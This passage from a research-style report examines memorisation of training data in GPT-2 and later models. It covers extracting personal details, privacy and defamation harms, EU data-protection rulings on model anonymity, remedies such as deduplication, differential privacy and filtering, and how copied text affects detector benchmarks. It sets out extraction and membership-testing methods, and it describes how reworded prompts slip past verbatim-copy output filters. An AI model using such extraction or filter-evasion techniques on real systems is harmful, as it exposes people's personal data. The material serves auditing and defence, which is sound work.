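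The scores were more useful for deciding whether to trust the chosen suffix, which was wrong almost half the time. The model's probability for the suffix separated correct suffixes from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.826. A score comparing the suffix's probability with and without the prefix reached 0.879. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the wrong suffixes, this second score accepted 41% of the correct ones, compared with 37% for probability alone.

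These AUCs are much higher than those of Duan and colleagues because the task is easier. The wrong suffixes were the model's failed guesses, and a model that hasn't memorised a passage usually spreads its probability over many continuations. The passages also came from a benchmark designed to be fairly easy to extract. The researchers also trained a classifier that saw only the words. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, it scored 0.642, against 0.875 for the best membership score, so the wording alone explained some but not most of the success.

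A model's confidence can also help distinguish a copied phone number from an invented one. Researchers fine-tuned two small models on Enron emails and prompted them with the text before each phone number. The probability the models gave to their answers separated correct numbers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.906 and 0.913. But every prompt in this test had a correct answer in the training data. Chatbot users often ask for numbers that weren't in the training data, so the result may not hold in ordinary conversations.

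### A procedure for checking a passage

1. Search the training data for the passage if the data is public, and search the web if it isn't. Look for near-duplicates as well as exact copies.
2. Use a suffix of at least 50 tokens where possible, and make sure the prompt doesn't reveal it. For a phone number or another short string, use random strings in the same format as controls.
3. Fix the model, decoding method, prompts, score and false positive rate before looking at any results.
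4. Collect at least 99 controls for a 1% false positive rate, and preferably 999 or more. Remove any that quote older text, and avoid machine-written text, which can have a high probability without having been in the training data.
5. Train a simple classifier on the words alone. If it can tell the candidates from the controls, find better controls.
6. Score the candidates and controls in the same way. With 999 controls and a 1% false positive rate, treat a passage as memorised only if it scores higher than the tenth-highest control.
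7. For each passage that passes, calculate how many attempts it would take to extract it. For each one that fails, report only that the test found no evidence of memorisation.

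## Judging the harm to privacy and reducing it

A tester who has established that a model memorised a passage still has to decide whether the leak harms anyone. This isn't obvious with GPT-2, because the personal details it printed came from public web pages. The researchers confirmed that the model had copied the details by finding those pages.

### Secrecy and contextual integrity

On the simplest view, privacy means secrecy, and a leak does harm when it reveals something confidential. Carlini and colleagues give the example of Gmail's autocomplete model, which was trained on users' private messages, so anyone who extracted a unique snippet from it would learn a secret. By this standard, GPT-2 leaked almost nothing confidential.

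Contextual integrity, a broader view developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that information should stay within the setting for which people shared it. A patient expects a doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist but not with the patient's employer, even though the doctor would be telling only one more person in either case.

The two views lead to different judgments about Peter W, whose contact details GPT-2 printed. Wallace and colleagues found his details on six professional web pages, and he had shared them as the contact for a software project. On the secrecy view, he lost nothing. On the other view, a customer-service chatbot that gave his number to a stranger with an unrelated complaint would use it in a way he never agreed to.

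Search engines also give out such details, but Wallace and colleagues argue that they do so in a well-defined context, the search results. GPT-2 prints a number with no source, so the reader can't see what it is for. This difference depends on the product, since a chatbot that searches the web and links to the page it used keeps much more of the context.

Secrecy is easier to test, since a tester only has to find out whether the information was already available. Contextual integrity requires judging what people expected when they published something, and reasonable people can disagree about that. But it accounts for harms that a secrecy test would not detect, including several in GPT-2's output.

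### What GPT-2 revealed about people

Of the 604 memorised samples, 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 included contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. Wallace and colleagues put the share with names or contact details at about 13%, which matches the sum of the two counts. A sample can belong to both categories, so the true share could be as low as 8%.

The business details are mostly harmless on either view, because a business publishes its phone number so that strangers will call. The 16 samples with private details are more like Peter W's case, because the details were public but their owners had not published them for every purpose.

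GPT-2 also produced the user names of six people from a chat log that appeared in only one training document. Wallace and colleagues describe what may be a separate case, in which the model attributed an invented conversation about transgender rights to two real users. Their user names appeared only twice on the web, both times in private chat logs leaked during GamerGate, an online harassment campaign. This is a problem even for the secrecy view, because the logs were public only through the leak and the users had not chosen to publish them.

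Some memorised pages had since disappeared from the web. The examples Carlini and colleagues mention were dull, such as error logs from a badly configured server whose owner later fixed it. But a model could also memorise a page that somebody later deleted because it was embarrassing or dangerous. Deleting a page normally makes its contents harder to find as copies expire, but a model that people have already downloaded keeps whatever it memorised, and nobody can withdraw every copy.

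One GPT-2 sample falsely described a murder victim as the perpetrator of an unrelated killing. Another began with the Instagram biography of a pornography producer, then wrongly described an American fashion model as a pornographic actress. The harm in both cases came from false statements rather than disclosed secrets. Carlini and colleagues class these samples as violations of contextual integrity, since the model combined facts from unrelated settings. Defamation seems a more natural description, and Wallace and colleagues also raise that possibility. The samples fall outside the definition of k-eidetic memorisation because the combined statements appear in no training document, so a test that counts only copied passages would miss some of the worst output.

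### How serious was the leak?

There is a good case that GPT-2's leak was mild. The researchers confirmed private individuals' contact details in only 16 of 600,000 samples, although the true number must be higher. Wallace and colleagues ask in their title whether GPT-2 knows your phone number, and they answer "Most likely not." The attack also gave no practical way to look up a chosen person, and anyone who wanted Peter W's number could have found it faster with a search engine.

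The harm was mild partly by design. Carlini explains that an extraction attack can do the most harm when the public can use a model but not see its training data, so the researchers avoided such a target. They also got permission from the people whose details they mentioned in their publications, and masked those details.

However, the attack did not depend on the data being public, so the same steps would work on a model trained on medical notes or company emails. Researchers had already extracted secrets from small models trained on the Enron emails. The GPT-2 experiment is therefore much better evidence of the risk a developer takes by training on confidential text than of the harm GPT-2 did.

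### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether or not it is secret, so it covers Peter W's number even if the number is on the web. It is harder to determine whether the model itself legally contains personal data, even when nobody is using it. If it does, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the dataset.

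In September 2024 the Irish regulator put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's national data protection authorities. The EDPB answered that December in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and somebody may still be able to extract it, even though its mathematical form looks nothing like the original. The opinion cites the attack on GPT-2, among other research.

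Under the Opinion, a model is anonymous only if both the probability of extracting training data about a person directly from the model and the probability of a user obtaining such data through prompts, intentionally or not, are insignificant. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost and the available technology.

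Both probabilities must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average rate of memorisation isn't enough. GPT-2 would probably fail this test, because a short snippet of web text was enough to make it output Peter W's details. A model built to supply personal data from its training set, or to imitate a particular person's voice, can't count as anonymous.

The Opinion leaves regulators to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. They may expect less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one that anyone can download. They should look at how the developer chose and cleaned the data, whether the training method limited memorisation, and how the model performed under attack. The EDPB warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. A developer who can't document a claim of anonymity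 may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

A model that isn't anonymous can still be legal, but its developer needs a legal basis for using the data. Most developers rely on "legitimate interest", which requires weighing the benefits against the effects on the people concerned. The GDPR would not apply to the later operation of a truly anonymous model, even if its developer had collected the training data unlawfully.

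Anonymity can also depend on who holds the data. The leading judgment, EDPS v SRB, dates from 4 September 2025, and draft guidance that takes account of it followed in July 2026, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's regulator, the IDPC. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same information can be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people in it and anonymous for one that can't. This distinction may help a company that keeps a model behind strong security. It helps much less if the company publishes the parameters, because some recipients will have the skill and the additional information to identify people.

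The draft also suggests testing whether an inference about somebody depends on that person's data by comparing the result from the full dataset with the result after removing everything about that person. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from knowledge about people in general. GPT-2 could complete a San Francisco address with the right postcode even if any one resident's page were missing from its training data, but it could hardly have produced Peter W's fax number without the pages that listed it. A developer can seldom afford to train a large model twice, so a tester would have to approximate this comparison with controls.

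In another of the draft's examples, an attacker infers the salaries of a company's employees but gets only one right. If the attacker can't tell which one, the technique isn't effective enough to identify anybody. Similarly, if a chatbot produces 17 real phone numbers and 83 invented ones, someone who sees them learns little about any one number without a way to pick out the real ones. But a web search or the model's own confidence can sometimes show which are real, so mixing real details with invented ones is weak protection.

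The EDPB also recommends repeating the assessment periodically, because attacks improve and more information becomes available to combine with the data. If identification becomes likely enough, anonymous data become personal again. The EDPB accepted comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

A second draft from the same month, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), comes close to contextual integrity. It says developers should weigh several interests, including people's control over data that they published for one purpose and that a developer then uses for another. Under the draft, neither putting something online nor failing to block scrapers counts as consent to scraping. The guidelines also apply the GDPR's accuracy principle to a model's output, which would cover a false accusation of murder as well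 as a copied phone number.

In 2021, Wallace and colleagues described it as a legal grey area whether a person could demand deletion from a model's training data, and whether the developer would then have to retrain the model from scratch. The EDPB acknowledges in its scraping guidelines that personal data can't easily be deleted from a trained model, so prevention matters more than it would for a database. In one of the guidelines' examples, the use of scraped data is generally acceptable because the developer uses only material that people have clearly made public and takes several precautions, including measures against memorisation.

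*Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft guidelines that address leaks of training data. The Council, a European human rights organisation, planned to adopt them in November 2026. Ireland's Data Protection Commission said on 4 December, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), that it had been in contact in recent weeks with several global technology companies about AI agents and the related training of models.

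### Removing duplicates

Repetition makes a passage easier to memorise, so the easiest remedy is to remove repeated text before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of doing this in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. One finds documents that are nearly the same and keeps a single version. The other finds any run of 50 tokens that occurs more than once, even in documents that otherwise differ.

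"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" compares models of 1.5 billion parameters, about the size of the largest GPT-2, trained on a web dataset called C4 and on two cleaned versions of it. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. With the original data, 1.9% of the generated tokens were in runs of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The share fell to 0.19% when near-duplicate documents were removed and to 0.14% when repeated runs were removed. Unlike most remedies, this one didn't reduce accuracy.

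In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that a sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one, which helps to explain such a large effect. Removing nine of the ten copies would therefore cut the risk to about a thousandth of its earlier level, rather than a tenth. Methods for detecting memorised text also did little better than chance on sequences that occurred only once.

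GPT-2's training data still contained repetition within pages. Carlini notes that many of the personal details each came from a single document, which in most cases repeated them. Removing repeated lines within pages would probably have stopped GPT-2 from memorising many of these details, and also the Reddit links on the pastebin page.

Deduplication can miss details like Peter W's, which appeared on six pages. A phone number is much shorter than the 50-token minimum for a match, so if the surrounding text differed from page to page, neither of Lee and colleagues' methods would have treated the six occurrences as duplicates. Lowering the minimum would catch the number but also delete a great many ordinary phrases. Even perfect deduplication leaves one copy, which a large model can sometimes memorise.

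In Nasr and colleagues' tests of the Pythia models, removing duplicates didn't reduce copying. One possible reason is that the developers trained the ordinary and deduplicated versions on the same total number of tokens, so the deduplicated models went through their smaller dataset about one and a half times. Repeating the whole dataset undoes part of the benefit of removing duplicates.

To retest, a developer should train two models that differ only in whether their training data was cleaned, generate the same amount of text with each, and check that text for passages copied from the original dataset. Checking only against the cleaned data could miss output that matches a version the cleaning removed. The developer should report results separately for passages that occurred only once in the original dataset, because the average will mostly reflect heavily repeated passages.

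### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be a randomised training procedure. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

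The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the less difference a record can make. The guarantee also covers anything people do with the model afterwards, including using prompts nobody has thought of yet, and none of the other remedies offers that.

Training normally adjusts the parameters using a gradient, which says how to change each parameter to make the training text more probable. The private version computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each of the $B$ examples in a batch, shrinks any that are too large, and adds random noise:

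$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

Here $C$ is the maximum length of a gradient, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. An unusual page can't move the parameters further than $C$ in any one step, and the noise hides much of that effect. The effects of patterns that many examples share add up, so the model can still learn them despite the noise. Large batches help because they spread the same noise over more examples, but they need more computing power.

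Google Research's *VaultGemma* (2025) reports training a 1-billion-parameter model in this way from the beginning. Each record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the guarantee had $\varepsilon\le 2$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$. When the researchers prompted the model with 50 tokens from training documents, they detected no memorisation of the next 50. Training this way made the model less accurate. By Google's account, it was about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier, such as the largest GPT-2.

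For example, suppose a model trained without a secret nine-digit number would have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing it after a certain prompt. If the number occurs in one training sequence, the guarantee limits that chance to $e^2$ in a billion plus $\delta$, or about 7.5 in a billion. If it occurs in $k$ sequences, the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and the $\delta$ term also grows.

| Training sequences with the number | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
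|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion |
| 1 | 7.5 in a billion |
| 6 | About 1 in 6,000 |
| 10 | 49% |

*Calculated from VaultGemma's $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for an invented secret.*

These are upper limits, and the real chance could be far lower. Still, a person whose details appear on six pages has a much weaker guarantee than someone whose details appear on one. Ideally, a record would contain everything about one person, but Carlini and colleagues point out that web pages carry no labels saying whose data they contain, and Wallace and colleagues add that one page may contain details of many people. Differential privacy also doesn't stop a model from memorising a famous novel or a common licence, because so many sequences repeat the same words.

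Models trained with looser differential privacy settings leak more personal details. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on legal cases, healthcare reviews and emails. Sentence-level differential privacy reduced the leakage of personal details, but about 3% of them still leaked.

A retest should check the guarantee as well as look for copies, since a programming error can invalidate it without anyone noticing. The tester trains some models with a planted canary and some without, then tries to tell them apart. By the definition, the test's true positive rate can't exceed $e^\varepsilon$ times its false positive rate, plus $\delta$. With VaultGemma's settings and a false positive rate of 1%, the test could identify at most 7.4% of the models that had seen the canary. If it reliably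 identified half of them, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least $\ln(0.5/0.01)$, or 3.9, and the claim of 2 would be false. Repeated training is too expensive for a large model, but testing small models trained with the same code will reveal many errors. Passing this audit doesn't prove the guarantee, because a better test might still show that it's false.

### Filtering personal data

A developer can also remove personal details before training. The EDPB's scraping guidelines recommend using pattern-matching programs to find details with a fixed format, such as phone and social security numbers, and excluding whole sites likely to contain sensitive material. Excluding sites would have been useful for GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues found that many of the potentially sensitive samples came from sites known for such content, including pastebin, the twelfth most common domain in the training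 data.

Pattern matching would have had less effect. At most 32 of the 604 memorised samples contained contact details, and some of these were social media names with no distinctive format. A pattern can't recognise a person's name, a user name in a chat log or a news report that later forms part of a false accusation. More elaborate programs can find most names, but then the developer has to decide which to delete. Wallace and colleagues would like to remove Peter W's details and keep the biography of a US president, but nothing in the text marks the first as private and the second as general knowledge.

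Even an accurate filter can leave a lot of personal data in a large dataset. If a dataset contained 100 million phone numbers and a filter caught 99% of them, a million would remain. The missed numbers would tend to be in unusual formats, and if a page listed one of them 50 times, all 50 copies would remain. Carlini and colleagues therefore regard filtering as a first line of defence. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from inventing phone numbers, some of which will belong to real people.

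The best way to retest is to plant made-up details in the raw data before the filter runs, in many formats and with different numbers of copies. Counting the details that get past the filter measures how well it works, and calculating their exposure after training measures what the model learned from them. The developer should also ask the finished model for contact details, as Perez and colleagues did, and compare the answers with the unfiltered data. Checking them against the filtered data would only repeat the filter's mistakes. If the filter failed to recognise a detail in the training data, it may also miss that detail when used to search the model's output.

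### Blocking copied output

An output filter compares each reply with the training data and stops or rewrites the copies, but it doesn't change what the model has memorised. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built an efficient version that checks every token as the model writes, and makes the model choose a different token whenever the next one would complete a run of words from the training data. By design, this prevents all verbatim copying of runs above a chosen length.

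*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* shows that a model could still leak memorised text when a filter blocked verbatim copies. Small changes to the style of a prompt led models to produce the text in a slightly different form, and sometimes the original prompt was enough. When the filter forbids one token, the model can pick a near-synonym or another punctuation mark and then return to the passage.

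When Cooper and colleagues extracted passages from OLMo 2 using greedy decoding and allowed up to five changes in 50 tokens, 62% of the passages were not exact copies. A filter that blocked only exact 50-token copies would have missed that 62%.

A filter that looks for shorter matches catches more near-copies. Five changes can divide a 50-token passage into at most six unchanged pieces, at least one of which must be eight tokens or longer, so a filter that blocked every eight-token match would catch all of these near-copies. But eight tokens is only about six words, and new writing repeats so many runs of that length that the filter would constantly interrupt ordinary prose. A better compromise is to use short matches to find suspicious replies, then measure how closely each one follows its source as a whole.

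Phone numbers are too short for either approach and need a separate filter. No copying filter would catch the false murder accusation, because no training document contains it. An output filter also works only when people use the model through the company's own service. The EDPB's Opinion notes that such measures may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model, who can run it without the filter.

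A retest should use near-verbatim matching, because the filter guarantees a good score on exact copies. Testers should repeat successful extraction prompts with changes to capitalisation, spacing, punctuation and language, and should include replies spread over several turns. They should also run the filter on text written after the training data ended, to measure how often it blocks harmless writing. They should then test the model with the filter switched off. The difference between the results with and without the filter measures the filter's effect, and the result without it applies if the model's parameters ever become public.

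## Detectors trained on GPT-2's output and its training data

Memorised text also causes problems for trained detectors, which are classifiers that learn from labelled examples to tell machine-written text from human-written text. If GPT-2 copied some of the examples labelled "machine" from the web, the detector learns from human writing with the wrong label. OpenAI's detector for GPT-2, released in November 2019, is a good case for estimating how much this matters, because OpenAI published texts of the kind it used and other researchers have measured the copying in them.

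### How OpenAI built the detector

In May 2019, OpenAI published a dataset of GPT-2's output and human-written pages. It contains 250,000 documents from the part of WebText that OpenAI had held back from GPT-2's training. For each of the four sizes of GPT-2, it also contains 250,000 texts produced by plain sampling and 250,000 produced by top-k sampling with k = 40. There are another 5,000 machine-written texts of each kind for validation and 5,000 for testing.

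OpenAI's first detector was a simple classifier based on how often a text used particular words and pairs of words. The stronger detector started from RoBERTa, a model that Liu, Ott and colleagues (*RoBERTa*, 2019) trained to predict hidden tokens in a text from the words on both sides. OpenAI fine-tuned two versions of it, with 125 million and about 355 million parameters, to distinguish WebText pages from GPT-2 samples.

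Solaiman and colleagues tested the detector on 5,000 WebText pages and 5,000 GPT-2 samples that they had not used in training. Each text was 510 tokens long. The detector was about 95% accurate on the output of the largest GPT-2, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was lower on shorter texts, and passed 90% only at around 100 tokens, or 70 English words.

### Sampling method and generator size

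The detector's accuracy depended heavily on how GPT-2 had chosen its tokens, both in the training examples and in the test.

| Detector | Plain sampling | Top-k | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 74.3% | 92.7% | – |
| RoBERTa, trained on top-k samples | 50.2% | 99.1% | 73.3% |
| RoBERTa, trained on nucleus samples | 94.4% | 96.4% | 96.0% |

*Accuracy on the output of the largest GPT-2, by the sampling method used for the test. The first row is from OpenAI's notes on its simple detector, and the others, for the larger RoBERTa, are from Solaiman and colleagues.*

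A detector trained on top-k samples was almost perfect on other top-k samples but no better than guessing on plain samples. In *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text*, Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2020) explain that top-k sampling uses common words too often, which leaves a statistical pattern that is easy to detect. Plain sampling doesn't leave this pattern, so a detector that relies on it would classify nearly every plain sample as human writing.

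Training on nucleus samples worked much better in all cases. One likely reason is that Solaiman and colleagues varied the nucleus threshold at random between 0.8 and 1. At 1, nucleus sampling is the same as plain sampling, so the examples covered a range of methods. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 Output Detector*, the released version was trained on a mixture of plain and nucleus samples.

Larger generators were harder to detect. The word-frequency detector's accuracy on plain samples fell from 88% for the smallest GPT-2 to 74% for the largest. The accuracy of the RoBERTa detector trained on nucleus samples from the largest model fell much less, from 96.7% to 94.4%. Detectors trained on a large model's output also did well on the output of smaller models, but those trained on a small model's output did poorly on the output of larger ones.

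OpenAI did not consider 95% accuracy high enough to use the detector alone, and recommended combining it with human judgement and metadata, such as how quickly an account posts. Three months earlier, OpenAI had estimated that a deployed detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

### Human writing with a machine label

A dataset of GPT-2's output would label a copy of the Vaughn Live user guidelines "machine". The label is right in the sense that GPT-2 produced the copy, but a person wrote the words. Most users of a detector want to know who wrote a text, so for their purpose the label is wrong when the text is copied.

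A detector that correctly recognised the guidelines as human writing would be marked wrong in a test. During training, the detector could learn to associate the guidelines with GPT-2 and then flag the original page as GPT-2's output.

The label "machine" is wrong only when most or all of a sample is copied. If GPT-2 copies one sentence and writes the other 300 words itself, "machine" is still a fair label. The extent of the problem therefore depends on the share of samples that are mostly or entirely copied, which is smaller than the share containing some copied text.

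### How much GPT-2 copies

In *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, Lee, Le and colleagues (2023) measured copying in OpenAI's dataset of GPT-2 output. They took 10,000 texts for each combination of the four model sizes and three sampling methods, and compared them with OpenWebText, the public recreation of WebText. For each text, a search engine found the ten most similar documents, and a program then looked for matching passages.

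They counted three kinds of match. A verbatim match had to share at least 256 characters with the source. A paraphrase replaced or rearranged the words. A borrowed idea condensed a longer passage into fewer sentences or expanded a shorter one.

| Sampling method | Verbatim | Paraphrased | Borrowed idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.47% | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| Top-k | 0.65% | 0.32% | 0.38% |
| Nucleus | 0.70% | 0.32% | 0.15% |

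*Share of GPT-2 texts containing each kind of match, from Lee and colleagues, who don't give the model size for these figures.*

Top-k and nucleus sampling led to more copying than plain sampling at every model size. Lee and colleagues suggest that discarding the less probable tokens makes a memorised token more likely to come next. With plain sampling, copying also increased with model size. A check on the largest model put its overall rate at about 1.5%, more than twice the 0.68% total of the three figures in the first row. But with top-k and nucleus sampling, the second-largest model copied the most. The researchers think errors in how they detected paraphrases and borrowed ideas may explain this.

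Only the verbatim matches clearly create a labelling problem. When GPT-2 rewords a passage, it is reasonable to call the result machine-written because the model produced the wording, even if the content came from somebody else. Some of the paraphrases may not be copies. For example, one GPT-2 photo caption describes Donald Trump's family arriving at a New Year's Eve party in Florida, and its supposed source is a caption about the family flying to Florida for the holidays. The captions share the names and a photographer's credit but describe different events.

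The verbatim figures are probably too low as a count of texts with some copying, because OpenWebText doesn't contain every page in WebText, the search covered only ten documents per text, and the program missed 13% of the copies in a test set made from OpenWebText. But they are too high as a count of wholly copied texts, because the median verbatim copy was 483 characters long, perhaps a fifth of a 510-token text.

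Some copies are long enough to fill a whole test item. The longest that Lee and colleagues found had 5,920 characters. They also report that an earlier study, *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021), found duplicated passages of 1,000 words. McCoy and colleagues still concluded that language models do not simply copy and can work familiar pieces into new text, which is consistent with these passages if long copies are rare.

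Copying also appears in samples generated for other purposes. Carlini and colleagues, for example, found a memorised passage in published GPT-3 samples. Anyone who had used those samples as examples of machine writing would have mislabelled that passage.

### What copying does to a test score

Suppose a test has $N$ human texts and $N$ texts labelled "machine", and a share $m$ of the second group is wholly copied from human writing. A perfect judge of authorship would get every human text right, along with every text that the model composed. The judge would also call the $mN$ copies human, and the test would count each of these answers as an error. The score is therefore

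$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{N+(1-m)N}{2N}=1-\frac{m}{2}$$

| Share wholly copied, $m$ | Copies among 5,000 samples | Perfect judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 99.95% |
| 0.7% | 35 | 99.65% |
| 1.5% | 75 | 99.25% |
| 10% | 500 | 95% |

*Calculated for a test of 5,000 human and 5,000 machine-labelled texts.*

If GPT-2 copied 0.1% of its samples, the lower bound from the extraction attack, copying would reduce a detector's accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. That is five errors in 10,000 texts, whereas a detector with 95% accuracy makes 500. Even if every match of any kind in the largest model's output were a wholly copied text, copying would account for only 75 of the 500. It could account for all of them only if GPT-2 had copied one sample in ten in full.

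The automated search by Nasr and colleagues found 0.135% of GPT-2's tokens in copied runs, which suggests that the true share is near the top row of the table. All the tokens in a wholly copied text count towards that figure, so if the texts are equally long, at most 0.135% of them can be wholly copied. The search missed some copies, but it would have to miss more than 90% of them for $m$ to reach 1.5%.

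Causes other than copying fit the detector's errors better. Jawahar and colleagues trained a RoBERTa detector on real Amazon reviews and reviews generated by GPT-2, then inspected 100 generated reviews that it had misclassified as human-written. They judged 73 to be fluent enough to confuse people too, and 27 of these were also very short, with a median of 24 words. Others contained factual errors, typing mistakes or contradictions that the detector had failed to use. They don't list copying as a cause, but they weren't looking for it and would probably have put a copied review in the "fluent" category.

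The formula describes a perfect judge, but a real detector can react to copies differently. If GPT-2 produced the same guidelines many times, some copies could end up in the detector's training examples and others in the test. A detector that learned to flag the guidelines would then score slightly higher, even though it would also flag the page they came from. Copies can therefore have only a small effect on the score and still lead to false accusations.

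A high score also does not show that a detector has learned anything general about authorship. Jawahar and colleagues describe an experiment by Wolff in which a RoBERTa detector caught 97% of GPT-2 texts. It caught only 23% when some words were misspelled, and 0.3% when characters were replaced with others that look the same.

### When copying could matter

Some models copy much more than GPT-2. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, 1.4% of the tokens generated by the larger RedPajama model were in copied runs. If all of these tokens were in wholly copied texts, a perfect judge would lose 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. That is still small compared with a 5% error, but large enough to reverse the order of two detectors that score 99.0% and 99.5%.

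Fine-tuning can also raise the share of outputs that reuse training data. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on research articles about COVID-19 and generated text with top-k sampling. About 5.5% of the texts contained a paraphrase from the new training data and 4.9% contained a borrowed idea, but only 0.46% contained a verbatim copy. Adding the three figures together would greatly overestimate the number of wrong labels.

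Greedy decoding is more likely than plain sampling to reproduce memorised text, because sampling tends to drift away from a memorised passage. A dataset of greedy samples also needs thousands of different prompts, since each prompt gives only one output, and the openings of real web pages are a convenient source. Greedily continuing these openings is close to an extraction test, so some of the samples could be copies of training data. Because greedy text is otherwise easy to detect, these copies could make up a noticeable part of the detector's remaining errors.

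Even a few wrong labels matter when the accuracy target is very strict. At a target of 99.99%, the top of the range that OpenAI considered necessary, even a perfect judge would fail if $m$ were above 0.02%, or one wholly copied text in 5,000.

The same applies to false positives, human texts that a detector flags as machine-written. *NormDetect* (2026) gives 0.1% as an example of a strict false positive rate for web text. On 5,000 human texts, that allows five mistakes. If a detector had learned to treat a common newsletter form or licence as machine writing, five human pages containing it would be enough to reach that limit.

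### RoBERTa's own training data

A different overlap affects the human half of the test. Before OpenAI fine-tuned it, RoBERTa had trained on over 160 GB of text, including 38 GB of OpenWebText. OpenWebText follows WebText's rule for choosing pages and is about the same size, with 8,013,769 documents according to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*. OpenWebText's makers had no reason to leave out the pages that OpenAI had held back, so RoBERTa had probably trained on many of the human pages in the detector's test, but not on the GPT-2 samples.

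The effect of this on the score can only be inferred, because the test behind the 95% figure didn't separate pages RoBERTa had been trained on from new ones. If the pages from its training data were easier for RoBERTa to predict, fine-tuning could have taught the detector to treat that familiarity as a sign of human writing. The test would then overstate the detector's accuracy on new pages, and the detector would wrongly flag new pages written by people more often than the test suggests.

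Solaiman and colleagues found that detectors based on RoBERTa were consistently more accurate than detectors based on a GPT-2 model of similar capacity, which fits this explanation. The researchers suggest that RoBERTa benefits from using the words on both sides of a gap. But RoBERTa had probably trained on the held-out pages and GPT-2 had not, so the overlap could also have contributed.

However, the overlap is unlikely to explain most of the detector's success, although it could still have added a point or two. Membership inference barely works on ordinary documents even in much larger models, so a model's familiarity with a typical page may be too faint to help. Jawahar and colleagues also report that a RoBERTa detector outperformed the alternatives on tweets, which were not in RoBERTa's original training data.

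Researchers could settle this with fairly little work, because OpenAI has published the human test pages and OpenWebText is public. They could split the pages by whether OpenWebText contains them and compare the detector's error rates on the two groups.

### Checking a detector's score

A tester can remove most of the labelling problem by searching the machine-written samples for runs of at least 50 tokens that also occur in OpenWebText or another large web collection, then removing samples that are mostly copied text from both the training examples and the test. Reporting the score before and after the removal shows how much the copies affected it. As a related precaution, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) excluded any test set that overlapped with a detector's training data when measuring how much machine-written text its detectors caught.

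The human texts need checking too. They should be new to the detector and the model it was built on, but old enough that a chatbot is unlikely to have written them. Pages first published between late 2019 and November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, would meet both conditions reasonably well for OpenAI's detector.

In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) applied this principle to Kazakh, using passages that provably existed before ChatGPT. OpenAI's detector, which is still widely downloaded, wrongly flagged 11.8% of the 1,530 human passages and 22.7% of the student reports and essays among them. It caught only about a fifth of the machine-written texts. This is an extreme test because the detector was trained on English, and it doesn't measure the false positive rate for English pages. It shows what can happen when somebody uses a detector outside the conditions in which it was originally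 tested.

Even text with a known date can be wrongly labelled as human. Ozaman, a native speaker, judged a new sample of 52 passages labelled as human and found only 33 valid. Most of the others were broken or cut short, but five read like machine translation. A program may have produced those sentences years before ChatGPT existed. If so, machine writing was labelled as human, the reverse of the error with GPT-2's copies of human text.

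False positives can also depend on the layout of a website. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that detectors set to a 1% false positive rate on benchmark texts exceeded that rate on real web pages. The errors clustered within particular sites, which suggests that the detectors were reacting to page templates. A tester should therefore sample many sites and count errors by site as well as by page.

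In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested both sizes of OpenAI's detector on the output of 11 models. They set the threshold each time so that the detector flagged 5% of human texts.

| Generator | Smaller detector | Larger detector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 84.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-3 | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| ChatGPT | 65.4% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4 | 42.4% | 33.8% |

*Share of machine-written texts that OpenAI's detectors caught, from Dugan and colleagues.*

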